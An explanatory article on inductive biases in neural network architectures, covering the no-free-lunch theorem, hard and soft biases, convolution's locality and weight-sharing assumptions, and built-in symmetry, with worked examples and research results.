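# Inductive biases in neural network architectures: what layers, connections and depth assume about the function to be learned

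## What an inductive bias is and why learning needs one

An inductive bias is any assumption that makes a learner choose one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Every system that learns from examples has one, because many functions fit any finite set of examples but disagree about cases outside it. In a neural network, part of the bias comes from the architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that an engineer chooses before training starts.

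### Learning a function from examples

Supervised learning starts from inputs paired with their correct outputs. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with one of ten labels such as "cat" or "truck". The *target function* is the true mapping from inputs to outputs, which for CIFAR-10 takes any such image to its correct label. The learner has to recover this function from a training set of labelled examples. The *training error* is the share of training examples the learned function gets wrong. The *test error* is the same share on examples the learner did not train on. Test error is the measure that matters, because the learned function is meant to label new images.

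The plainest kind of neural network is the *fully connected network*, in which every unit of a layer receives every output of the layer before (many sources call it a multilayer perceptron, or MLP). With one hidden layer it computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $x$ is the input as a list of numbers, the matrices $W_1, W_2$ and the vectors $b_1, b_2$ hold the adjustable weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function of each number separately, often $\max(0, z)$. Without $\sigma$ the two matrices would collapse into one, and the network could compute only linear functions. A deeper network repeats the inner step.

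Training usually means *gradient descent*. A loss function $L$ measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Each step moves all the weights $\theta$ a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size.

The *hypothesis space* of an architecture is the set of functions it can represent with some setting of its weights. For fully connected networks this set is enormous. These networks assume nothing about the structure of the input except its size. Given enough depth and width, they can approximate any function, as Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*. People often cite this ability to explain why neural networks work. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires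 Universal Induction*, call that explanation misleading, because even histograms have an equivalent property and nobody expects them to recognise cats. Besides being able to represent the target function, a learner has to pick it out from all the other functions that fit the training data.

### What four examples leave open

The difficulty appears even in a problem small enough to count by hand. A function from three bits to one bit assigns 0 or 1 to each of eight possible inputs, so there are $2^8 = 256$ such functions. A learner that sees the correct outputs for 000, 001, 011 and 111 can rule out all but $2^4 = 16$ of them, one for each way of assigning outputs to the other four inputs. All 16 have zero training error. At the input 100, eight of them output 0 and eight output 1, and the same even split holds at 010, 101 and 110. The examples have eliminated 240 functions without making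 either output more likely at any unseen input.

The same is true of larger problems. With $n$ possible inputs, $k$ possible outputs and $m$ distinct examples, Ebtekar and colleagues count $k^{n-m}$ functions that fit the examples, and at every unseen input, equal numbers of these functions give each of the $k$ outputs.

In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell concluded that a learner without bias cannot generalise. He defined bias, in the words that Gordon and desJardins quote, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. A learner with no such basis has to give equal weight to every function that fits the examples. Any vote among these functions on a new example ends in a tie, so the learner can classify only the examples it has already seen.

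If the learner assumes that the output depends only on how many ones the input contains, there are $2^4 = 16$ possible functions, because that number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The four examples happen to include one input for each number of ones, so only one of these functions fits them. It gives the learner an output for every unseen input, and all of these outputs are correct if the assumption is true.

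Suppose it is false, and the target simply copies the first bit.

| Input | Number of ones | Correct output | Learner's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 (seen) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 (seen) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 (seen) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 (seen) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The learner fits all four training examples but gets three of the four unseen inputs wrong, which is worse than random guessing would do on average. The training error is zero, so it doesn't reveal the problem. One more example would, because the correct output is 1 for 100 and 0 for 001, and a function of the number of ones must give both inputs the same output.

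A learner *overfits* when its training error is low and its error on new inputs is much higher. It *underfits* when its training error stays high because its hypothesis space contains no good approximation to the target. In the example, the same false assumption leads to overfitting with four training examples and underfitting with five.

A small hypothesis space is the classical protection against overfitting, but small size alone does not ensure that the space contains the target function. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with functions on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. Given that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, nearly everyone guesses $f(x) = x$. But $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ fits just as well, and it maps 0 to 9. Class size does not favor either function. The first is one of 361 linear functions. The second is one of 130,321 polynomials of degree three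 or less, but it also belongs to a class of exactly 361, the cubics that begin $x^3 - 4x^2$. Given enough examples, either small class will probably keep training and test error close together, but choosing the one that contains the target requires knowledge of the problem.

A learner can get its bias from earlier problems, as people do all the time, but it must start with some assumption to learn from those problems. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each past problem as a single example and repeat the count. However many problems the learner has solved, the possible next problems again divide evenly.

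### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, extended this kind of reasoning to compare learning algorithms by their error on inputs outside the training set. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, each does better than the other on the same number of targets. All algorithms therefore have the same average error when every target is weighted equally.

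In the three-bit problem, whatever a learner predicts for the four unseen inputs, one of the 16 remaining targets makes all four predictions right, four make three right, six make two right, four make one right and one makes none right. The average is two out of four. The number-of-ones learner gets this average, and so would a learner that always predicted the opposite. Wolpert gives a more surprising example. Cross-validation, the routine practice of choosing the algorithm that does best on data held back from training, has the same average as "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the one that does worst.

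How much this matters depends on whether the equal weights are justified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, object that a uniform average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since it makes every unseen label a coin toss whatever the examples were. They see no reason to grant that assumption. They still accept that for every learner that works from data alone, there is some target on which it does badly and another learner does well. This weaker claim needs no average, and it is enough to show that every such learner has a bias that hurts its performance on some target.

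Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, go further and argue that the theorem should play no part in decisions about real models, because real data look nothing like a uniform draw over targets. They compare the two using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A random string has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of being compressible by 21 bits or more. A network that predicts labels well also provides a short code for them, so Goldblum and colleagues used networks to compress the labels of real datasets. Even counting the size of the compressed network and the decompression code, the labels of CIFAR-10 and of most of the tabular datasets they tried shrank well below their plain encoding, which would almost never happen with labels drawn uniformly.

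They also took tables with no spatial structure, on subjects such as airline delays, arranged the columns as the pixels of an image, and trained a small convolutional network (an architecture designed for images) on them. The network generalised well. A bound on the test error, calculated only from the training error and the compressed size of the network, nearly matched the measured error, so they attribute the result to a general preference for simple functions. An architecture's other biases can evidently help it generalise even when its best-known assumption is irrelevant to the dataset.

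Wolpert had already addressed part of this reply in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). He denies that the theorems recommend a uniform distribution, and adds that showing real problems to be non-uniform does not, by itself, justify any particular algorithm. Performance depends on how well the algorithm is *aligned* with the targets that actually come up. Goldblum and colleagues do argue that networks and real data are aligned, since both lean towards low complexity, so the remaining dispute is mostly about whether "simple" adequately describes what they share. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) doubt that it does. The length of a description depends on the language used, and they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to low error on new data. Their objection does not undermine the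 compression measurements, but it does mean that anyone who uses "simple" to explain why a network generalises needs to define the word and provide evidence each time.

*The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) attributes the success of neural networks partly to a selection effect: the problems that scientists and engineers care about are rarely arbitrary, and training can discover some of their structure. This position is more modest and needs no universal measure of simplicity, but it leaves open which structures a given combination of architecture and optimiser can find.

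### Hard and soft bias

A *hard bias* removes functions from the hypothesis space. A *soft bias* is a preference among functions that all remain in it. The number-of-ones assumption was hard, since it removed 240 of the 256 functions before the learner received any data. A soft version would keep all 256 and choose, among those that fit the examples, the one that breaks the number-of-ones rule at the fewest inputs. With the original four examples, it gives the same answers as the hard version. If we add the fifth example, 100 with output 1, the soft learner can fit it as an exception to the rule. At 010, outputs 0 and 1 are now tied. The learner still wrongly outputs 0 for 101 and 110, because data override a soft bias only at the inputs they cover, and the examples include neither of these.

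*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes the same choice between hard and soft biases for networks. A convolutional layer has a hard bias: it is a fully connected layer with most of the connections removed and many of the remaining weights forced to be equal. The soft version keeps the fully connected layer and adds a penalty to the loss, which grows with the size of the weights that a convolutional layer would lack and with the differences between the weights that it would share. Increasing the penalty strengthens the bias.

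Wilson's running example is a high-order polynomial $\sum_j w_j x^j$ with a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, where $\gamma > 1$, which penalizes the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. If the data lie on a line, the fit is a line, even though the polynomial could fit the same points with many other curves. In Wilson's tests on three regression problems, a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty matched or beat both a plain 2nd-order and a plain 15th-order polynomial at every training set size. Wilson concludes that hard biases are unnecessary and arguably undesirable.

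In large networks, the soft biases do seem to matter most. The best-known evidence is a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of an image dataset with random ones. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, standard networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, yet the same networks reached low test error when trained on the true labels. Their hypothesis spaces therefore include functions that fit random labels, and training can find them. Something other than a hard limit must lead the networks to better functions when the labels are real. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a paper on language models and linguistics, makes this point in reply to critics who note that every learner has a fixed hypothesis space and therefore some hard constraint. The critics are right about that, but a constraint that still allows a network to fit random labels explains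 little about why it succeeds on real ones.

### Where a network's biases come from

Architecture is one source of bias among several. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists it beside the training data, the loss function and the optimisation. A few examples give the flavour:

- **Data augmentation.** Engineers often add distorted copies of the training inputs, such as rotated or zoomed images. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) counts this as an inductive bias because it takes prior knowledge of which distortions are harmless.
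- **Loss function.** *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) contrasts squared with absolute error. If a model must predict a single number for the outputs 0, 0 and 9, squared error selects the mean, 3, and absolute error selects the median, 0.
- **Optimiser.** Gradient descent ends at some of the equally good fits rather than others, a preference known as the implicit bias of the optimiser.
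- **Initialisation.** Random starting weights make some functions more probable than others before any training (the function prior).

Separating these sources in practice is hard, as an experiment by Bencomo and colleagues on initial weights shows. In one of their tasks, which resembles the three-bit problem, a network has to learn from a few labelled images which objects belong to a concept. Each object has four two-valued features, so there are 16 possible objects. With five examples, random initial weights and 200 training steps, a fully connected network reached 63.5% accuracy, while a convolutional network, a recurrent network (which reads its input in sequence) and a transformer (the architecture of most language models) all reached about 72%. The researchers then used *meta-learning*, tuning the initial weights and step sizes over many similar tasks so that a single gradient step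 on a new task would improve the network as much as possible. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 86%, and the gap between the best and worst architectures shrank from about 8 points to 3.5.

So some of an architecture's apparent effect comes from combining it with random initial weights. The result is limited because the networks were small, and all four architectures failed badly on tasks far from the ones used for tuning.

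Of the sources of inductive bias, architecture can impose the strictest assumptions. *Regularization for Deep Learning* (2017) notes that data and loss terms impose assumptions softly and adjustably, while hardwiring an assumption into the architecture is harsher. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) pairs common designs with what they assume. Depth, for instance, goes with the assumption that complicated functions are compositions of simpler ones. When such an assumption matches the data, the network can generalize beyond its training cases. In *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) trained a network to classify directed graphs, which are sets of points joined by arrows. The numbering of the points is arbitrary, so they used an architecture that is unaffected by it. The network trained only on graphs with seven and eight points but could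 also classify graphs with nine.

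## Convolution: assuming that patterns are local and can appear anywhere

The hard bias of a convolutional layer consists of two constraints. *Locality* means that each output depends only on a small window of neighbouring inputs, and *weight sharing* means that the layer applies the same weights to every window. For images, this amounts to assuming that useful patterns, such as edges and corners, fit into small windows and look alike wherever they appear.

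### From fully connected to convolutional

Take five inputs in a row, $x_1$ to $x_5$, and five outputs. Leaving out bias terms and the nonlinear function $\sigma$, a fully connected layer computes $y = Wx$ with 25 independent weights. The first step sets every weight to zero that connects positions more than one apart, which leaves 13 (left). The second step makes each weight depend only on where the input lies relative to the output, which leaves three (right):

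$$
\begin{pmatrix} w_{11}&w_{12}&0&0&0\\ w_{21}&w_{22}&w_{23}&0&0\\ 0&w_{32}&w_{33}&w_{34}&0\\ 0&0&w_{43}&w_{44}&w_{45}\\ 0&0&0&w_{54}&w_{55}\end{pmatrix}
\;\longrightarrow\;
\begin{pmatrix} b&c&0&0&0\\ a&b&c&0&0\\ 0&a&b&c&0\\ 0&0&a&b&c\\ 0&0&0&a&b\end{pmatrix}
$$

The three numbers $(a, b, c)$ are a *filter*. It slides along the input and computes $y_i = a x_{i-1} + b x_i + c x_{i+1}$, with zeros replacing the missing neighbours at the two ends (*zero padding*). For example, the filter $(-1, 1, 0)$ subtracts from each input the one on its left. It turns 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, marking where the values increase. A layer that connects each output only to nearby inputs, but doesn't use the same weights at every position, is *locally connected*. Such layers are less common, but they make it possible to separate the effects of the two assumptions.

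In an image the window is a square, and each pixel holds several numbers (*channels*), such as its amounts of red, green and blue. A layer usually applies many filters, each of which produces one output channel. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. With 16 filters and 3 × 3 windows, the layer has 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 outputs, and each of them depends on 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 inputs. Ignoring borders and bias terms, the weights come to:

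| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3,072 inputs × 16,384 outputs | 50,331,648 |
| Locally connected | 27 inputs × 16,384 outputs | 442,368 |
| Convolutional | 27 inputs × 16 filters | 432 |

Locality cuts the number by a factor of about 114, and weight sharing by a further 1,024, the number of positions in the image.

Stacking layers relaxes the assumption of locality. The output of one 3 × 3 layer depends on inputs up to one pixel away. After eight such layers, it depends on inputs up to eight pixels away, a window of 17 × 17 called the *receptive field*. In networks that also shrink the image between layers, the receptive field can cover the whole image. The locality assumption that remains in such a network is mostly that nearby pixels should be combined before distant ones.

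The evidence is poor that convolution succeeds because having fewer weights leaves less room for overfitting. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, trained both kinds of network at several depths and widths on CIFAR-10, and the convolutional ones had clearly higher test accuracy whatever the number of weights. The advantage also can't come from representing extra functions, because the right-hand matrix above is one possible setting of $W$, so a fully connected network can represent any function that a convolutional one can.

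### Shifts, borders and pooling

A layer is *shift-equivariant* if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount. For convolution the proof takes one line. Write the layer as $y_i = \sum_m v_m x_{i+m}$, where $v_m$ is the filter weight for the input $m$ places to the right. If $x'_i = x_{i-s}$ is the same input shifted by $s$ places, then

$$y'_i = \sum_m v_m x'_{i+m} = \sum_m v_m x_{i+m-s} = y_{i-s}.$$

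The last equality holds only if the weights are the same at every position $i$, so it fails for a locally connected layer. Applying $\sigma$ to each number separately preserves shift equivariance, and so does stacking shift-equivariant layers. In the example, moving the step one place to the right, to 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, also moves the mark one place to the right, to 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.

Equivariance is only approximate because of the borders. The input 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 contains no step, but the filter outputs 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 because the zero added to the left of the first input creates one. Equivariance is exact only with *circular padding*, which joins the two ends of the row, and few practical networks use it. With zero padding, the outputs near an edge carry some information about absolute position.

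A classifier needs invariance more than equivariance, since its label for a cat should stay the same when the cat moves across the picture. Networks partly achieve this by *pooling*, which replaces a group of neighbouring outputs with their maximum or average. Suppose a filter produces 0, 0, 1, 0 and the next layer keeps the larger number of each pair, which gives 0, 1. If the pattern moves one place to the right, the filter produces 0, 0, 0, 1, and the pooled result is still 0, 1. If it moves one place to the left instead, the filter produces 0, 1, 0, 0 and the pooled result changes to 1, 0. So this kind of pooling removes the effect of some small shifts but not others. Repeating it over several layers removes the effect of larger shifts. Pooling over the whole image at once removes all information about position, apart from border effects, so later layers cannot use it.

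### How many examples each assumption saves

A learner's *sample complexity* is the number of training examples it needs to reach a given error. *How Many Samples are Needed to Estimate a Convolutional Neural Network?* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gave an early proof that, for networks without nonlinear functions, sample complexity grows with the size of the filter if the network is convolutional and with the size of the whole input if it is fully connected. The convolutional network assumes both that patterns are local and that they can appear anywhere, while the fully connected network assumes neither, so the comparison doesn't show how much each assumption contributes to the difference.

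One standard way of bounding test error, which uses the sizes of a network's weight matrices, does not help answer that question. In *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds*, Pitas, Loukas and colleagues (2019) derived such bounds for convolutional and locally connected networks and got the same form for both, up to logarithmic factors. They attributed this to the method. In one experiment, they took 10,000 training and 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10 and replaced half of each set with shifted copies of the other half. At equal values of the complexity measure, the gap between training and test error was smaller than on ordinary images. This suggests that the network benefited from its treatment of shifts in a way the measure did not capture, though the experiment varied the data and not the architecture.

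Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, proved a separation between all three kinds of network on a single task. Each input consists of $k$ patches of $d$ numbers, and one hidden pattern $w^*$, also of $d$ numbers, is shared by all examples. Each example has a random label, +1 or −1, and a randomly chosen patch that contains $w^*$ if the label is +1 and $-w^*$ if it is −1. Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is then added to the whole input. The task is a crude model of a photograph in which a cat may appear anywhere against an irrelevant background.

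The three networks each have $k$ hidden units and the same nonlinear function, which outputs zero for weak responses and so filters out patches of pure noise. In the fully connected network every unit has its own weights for all $kd$ inputs. In the local one, each unit has $d$ weights for its own patch. In the convolutional one, all units share a single set of $d$ weights. With $k = 16$ and $d = 9$, the input could be a 12 × 12 image cut into sixteen 3 × 3 patches:

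| Network | Examples needed (order of growth) | With $k=16$, $d=9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least $k^2 d$ | 2,304 |
| Locally connected | at least $kd$, at most $k(k+d)$ | 144 to 400 |
| Convolutional | at most $k+d$ | 25 |

The numbers are useful only for comparison, because all the bounds omit constants and the upper bounds also omit logarithms. All the bounds contain a factor $\sigma^2$.

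The factor $d$ arises because learning a pattern of $d$ numbers takes on the order of $d$ useful examples. In the local network, each unit has to learn the pattern for its own patch, and only one example in $k$ has the pattern there. The units don't share what they learn, so each needs its own useful examples, and the total is on the order of $kd$. The fully connected network also has to learn $k$ versions of the pattern, one for each place, but its architecture doesn't indicate which inputs belong together. It has to find each version among all $kd$ inputs, which takes on the order of $kd$ useful examples instead of $d$, so the total is on the order of $k \times kd = k^2d$. In the convolutional network, every example trains the same filter, wherever the pattern is, so both factors of $k$ disappear.

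Lahoti and colleagues attribute the added $k$ in the bound $k + d$ to their analysis of gradient descent, which follows two updates. The first gives the filter a weak resemblance to the pattern, just enough for the nonlinear function to remove the noise patches. The second learns the pattern from the remaining patches. The lower bounds hold for gradient descent and other methods that treat all directions of a unit's input alike. An unrestricted method could simulate a convolutional network inside a fully connected one and would need no more examples than the convolutional network.

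The task suits convolution well. The patches do not overlap, their borders coincide with the network's windows, and the pattern never changes size or shape. The bounds show how much convolution's assumptions help when they are exactly true, and the assumptions will usually help less on real images.

They also depend on the pattern appearing in different positions. In another task from the same paper by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, the input is a string of $n$ bits, and the label depends only on $k$ consecutive bits at a fixed but unknown position. For $k$ around $\log n$, they prove that gradient descent can train a convolutional network on any such pattern in polynomial time. The core of the proof doesn't use weight sharing, and the same result holds for locally connected networks.

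Fully connected networks fail on some of these patterns, notably *parity*, where the label indicates whether the number of ones among the $k$ bits is odd or even. The initial weights are drawn at random in the same way for every input position, so a run of neighbouring bits is no easier for a fully connected network to find than any other set of bits. Among 100 bits there are 94 runs of seven, but about 16 billion sets of seven. The expected squared size of the first gradient is at most roughly the size of the network divided by the number of sets, so training makes almost no progress unless the network is enormous. More data would not help, because this bound applies to the exact gradient averaged over all possible inputs.

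Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested this on rows of handwritten digits, where the label was the parity of the middle three digits. Convolutional and local networks did well at every length, while fully connected networks got worse as the rows grew and performed at chance at 19 digits. The local networks clearly outperformed the convolutional ones. The paper doesn't explain this difference, but it is consistent with the idea that weight sharing helps little when the pattern's position is fixed. In a second version, the label depended on the first, middle and last digits. The fully connected networks did much better than the other two on short rows, and all three did poorly on long rows.

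### Shuffled pixels and absolute positions

An extreme way to break locality is to shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way. This loses no information, and a fully connected network learns the shuffled images as well as the originals because its weights are initialised without regard to pixel order. A convolutional network learns them less well because each of its windows now contains pixels from all over the image.

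Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that, for their bit patterns, a learner cannot feasibly search for the architecture whose grouping undoes the shuffle. If the order of the bits is unknown, the learner has to find an arbitrary set of $k$ relevant bits, and no known algorithm does that in polynomial time when $k$ is around $\log n$. The search is probably easier for photographs. The known barriers concern independent random bits, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so a learner could recover much of the original order from these correlations without using any labels. A false assumption of locality also doesn't always prevent a network from learning, as Goldblum and colleagues' convolutional network for tables showed.

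Weight sharing can fail on tasks that depend on where something is. Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018) showed this in *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution* with a task that looks trivial. The network receives two coordinates and has to light up the corresponding pixel on a 64 × 64 canvas. The researchers trained on a random 80% of the 3,136 possible positions and tested on the rest. The best convolutional network, which had about 200,000 weights and took over an hour to train, got 86% of the test positions right, although every one of them was close to several training positions. When the researchers held back a whole quadrant for testing instead, accuracy there was almost zero.

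The task is difficult because a shift-equivariant network that receives the same two coordinates at every position must also produce the same output at every position. The networks in the experiment were slightly less constrained because they built up the canvas through a series of enlarging layers, but they still could not directly compare a pixel's position with the requested one. The largest of them memorised the training set.

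Liu and colleagues' remedy, CoordConv, adds two channels to a layer's input, one containing each pixel's row number and the other its column number. The network can then compute the distance between each position's coordinates and the requested ones, and respond only where the distance is zero. This computation is the same at every position, so shared weights can do it. With 7,500 weights and 10 to 20 seconds of training, CoordConv networks were perfect on both test sets.

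Adding two coordinate channels to the layer counted earlier raises the number of weights from 432 to 720, whereas giving up weight sharing would raise it to 442,368. If training sets the weights on the coordinate channels to zero, the layer becomes an ordinary convolution, so CoordConv replaces a hard bias towards equivariance with a soft one. In less artificial tests, CoordConv improved the boxes that an object detector drew around handwritten digits. Game-playing agents that used it scored higher on some Atari games and not significantly lower on the others.

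### Predicting new images from the two assumptions

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, set out to calculate, using only the training images, a random starting point and the two assumptions of convolution, which picture a network would generate. This is more ambitious than most experiments on architectures, which measure the effect of an assumption by a single number, the test error.

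A *diffusion model* is a network that learns to remove noise from images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in many small steps. For a finite training set $x_1, \dots, x_N$, mathematics supplies the best possible way of doing this. Given a noisy image $z$, the optimal estimate of the clean one is a weighted average of training images,

$$\hat{x}(z) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - \alpha x_i \rVert^2}{2(1-\alpha^2)}\right),$$

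where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the original is left at the current noise level. The closer $z$ is to a (dimmed) training image, the more weight that image gets, which pulls $z$ closer still. A network that computed this formula exactly would therefore always end at a copy of a training image. Diffusion models do produce new images, so they must fall short of the optimum in some useful way.

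Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best solution for a network that must satisfy one or both assumptions. With equivariance alone, the average also runs over all shifted versions of the training images, and the network can generate only shifted copies of them. With locality alone, each pixel has its own weights, which depend on how well the small window around it matches the window at the same position in each training image. Distant parts of the picture can then end up matching different training images. With both assumptions, each window can match windows from anywhere in any training image. The result is a mosaic where every pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch that best fits its surroundings.

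Their simplest example uses 3 × 3 pixel windows and a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. The unrestricted optimum can generate only those two images. The local versions can generate any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 window around it. An enormous number of pictures meet this condition, including one with a black left half and a white right half.

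To test the theory, they trained convolutional diffusion models on four datasets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (FashionMNIST), CIFAR-10 and faces (CelebA). They used a ResNet, here a plain stack of eight layers with a 17 × 17 receptive field, and a UNet, which shrinks and re-enlarges the image and so can draw on all of it. Network and theory started from the same noise, and $r^2$ measured how well the two final images agreed, pixel by pixel. A selection of their medians over 100 images:

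| Network and dataset | Local and equivariant | Local only | Copying a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet, MNIST | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| UNet, FashionMNIST | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| UNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| UNet, CelebA | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| ResNet, MNIST | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| ResNet with circular padding, MNIST | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

This is a remarkably close fit for a theory that predicts individual outputs. In the UNets, nearly all of the improvement comes from locality, which raises the agreement on CIFAR-10 from 0.41 to 0.87, while equivariance adds only 0.03. Equivariance matters more for the ResNet on MNIST, especially with circular padding, which removes the borders that the network could use to infer a pixel's position. The theory also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last steps the windows are less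 than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg however many legs there are elsewhere.

On faces, the theory matches the UNet better when it does not assume equivariance. Eyes and mouths are in nearly the same place in every CelebA picture, so absolute position is useful. The UNet's receptive field reaches the zero padding at the border from every pixel, so the network can work out where each pixel is. The ResNet's receptive field does not reach that far from every pixel, and its faces are less well structured. This qualifies the CoordConv result, because it shows that a convolutional network with a large enough receptive field can recover absolute position by itself, at least when position helps it fit the data.

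The theory does take one thing from the trained network, the window size at each step of generation. The window has to shrink from much of the image down to 3 × 3, and Kamb and Ganguli could not predict the sizes in advance, so they chose those that best matched the network. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), a later paper that puts several such theories into a common form, still describes this schedule as tuned by hand. The fit is also worse for networks with *attention* layers, which let every position draw on every other. For a UNet of that kind on CIFAR-10, the median was 0.77, against 0.48 for copying. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (November 2026) extended the approach to models that generate discrete symbols instead of pixel values. It worked for models that corrupt the data by swapping symbols at random, but models that mask symbols required further assumptions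 about architecture and optimisation, beyond locality and equivariance.

The UNet's architecture permits every output to depend on the whole image, so a hard bias cannot explain why, by the end of the process, the network behaves as if its windows were 3 × 3. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, trace this locality to the images themselves. They show that the best possible *linear* denoiser, which has no convolutional structure, is local in much the same way, because nearby pixels are correlated and distant ones much less so. On specialised datasets with different correlations, the patterns of dependence are drastically different. Lukoianov and colleagues also built a denoiser on this principle, and it matched a trained network better than earlier hand-designed ones did. The architecture still matters, as the difference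 between the ResNet's faces and the UNet's shows, but correlations in the data seem to explain the UNet's locality better than its convolutions do.

Training time also affects whether the networks copy their training images. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained UNets on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that with 2,048 images and enough training, the networks began to copy. Earlier work that they review found that the number of steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the training set, so training on large datasets normally stops long before that point. Whatever keeps these networks from copying is therefore at most a soft bias, and Marion and Wu acknowledge that it is still poorly understood how much of it comes from the architecture and how much from stopping early.

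## Symmetry: building it into the layers or learning it from data

Sharing weights across positions makes a convolutional layer equivariant to shifts. Other problems have other symmetries. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and renumbering a graph's nodes doesn't change the graph. For each symmetry, one equation determines which weights a layer has to share. An engineer can impose that equation or let the network learn the symmetry instead, usually from transformed copies of the training data. Researchers still disagree about which works better at large scale.

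### What a symmetry requires of a layer

A *group* is a set of transformations that includes the reverse of every member and the result of carrying out any two members in turn. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group: two rotations by 90 degrees make one by 180, and a rotation by 270 degrees undoes one by 90. A network $\Phi$ is equivariant to a group if, for every transformation $g$ in the group and every input $x$,

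$$\Phi(T_g x) = T'_g\,\Phi(x),$$

where $T_g$ is the effect of $g$ on inputs and $T'_g$ its effect on outputs. These effects can differ. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it, but its energy stays the same. Invariance is the special case where $T'_g$ changes nothing, as Cohen and Welling (2016) point out in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*.

The assumption in the three-bit problem that the output depends only on the number of ones was an invariance of this kind. Two inputs with the same number of ones are reorderings of each other, so a function that ignores the order of the bits must give them the same output.

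For a linear layer $\Phi(x) = Wx$, the condition becomes $W T_g x = T'_g W x$. Two matrices that give the same result for every $x$ are equal, so

$$W T_g = T'_g W \quad \text{for every } g.$$

If the group acts on inputs and outputs in the same way, $W$ must commute with every $T_g$.

Suppose the input lists one number for each of $n$ objects in a set, and the order of the list is arbitrary. The group then consists of all permutations $\pi$, and the condition on individual weights is $W_{\pi(i)\pi(j)} = W_{ij}$. Some permutation takes any diagonal position of the matrix to any other, so all the diagonal weights must be equal. Some permutation also takes any pair of different objects to any other such pair, so all the off-diagonal weights must be equal too. No permutation takes a diagonal position to an off-diagonal one. Of the $n^2$ weights, only two free numbers remain, here for $n=3$:

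$$W = \begin{pmatrix} a&b&b\\ b&a&b\\ b&b&a \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y_i = (a-b)\,x_i + b \sum_j x_j.$$

With $a = 2/3$ on the diagonal and $b = -1/3$ everywhere else, the layer subtracts the mean from each input, turning 1, 5, 3 into −2, 2, 0. Swapping the first two inputs swaps the first two outputs. *Deep Learning with Sets and Point Clouds* (2016) uses swaps of two objects to prove that a matrix has this property for every reordering of the inputs only if its diagonal entries are all equal and its off-diagonal entries are all equal.

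The same counting works for other groups, with one free weight for each set of matrix positions that the group maps onto one another. A 5 × 5 matrix has 25 free weights without any symmetry, two if it must commute with all permutations, and five if it must commute only with shifts around a circle, one for each offset between input and output. The convolutional filter in the earlier example had three weights because locality removed two of these five. Shift symmetry explains why a convolutional layer shares weights, while its small windows come from the separate assumption of locality.

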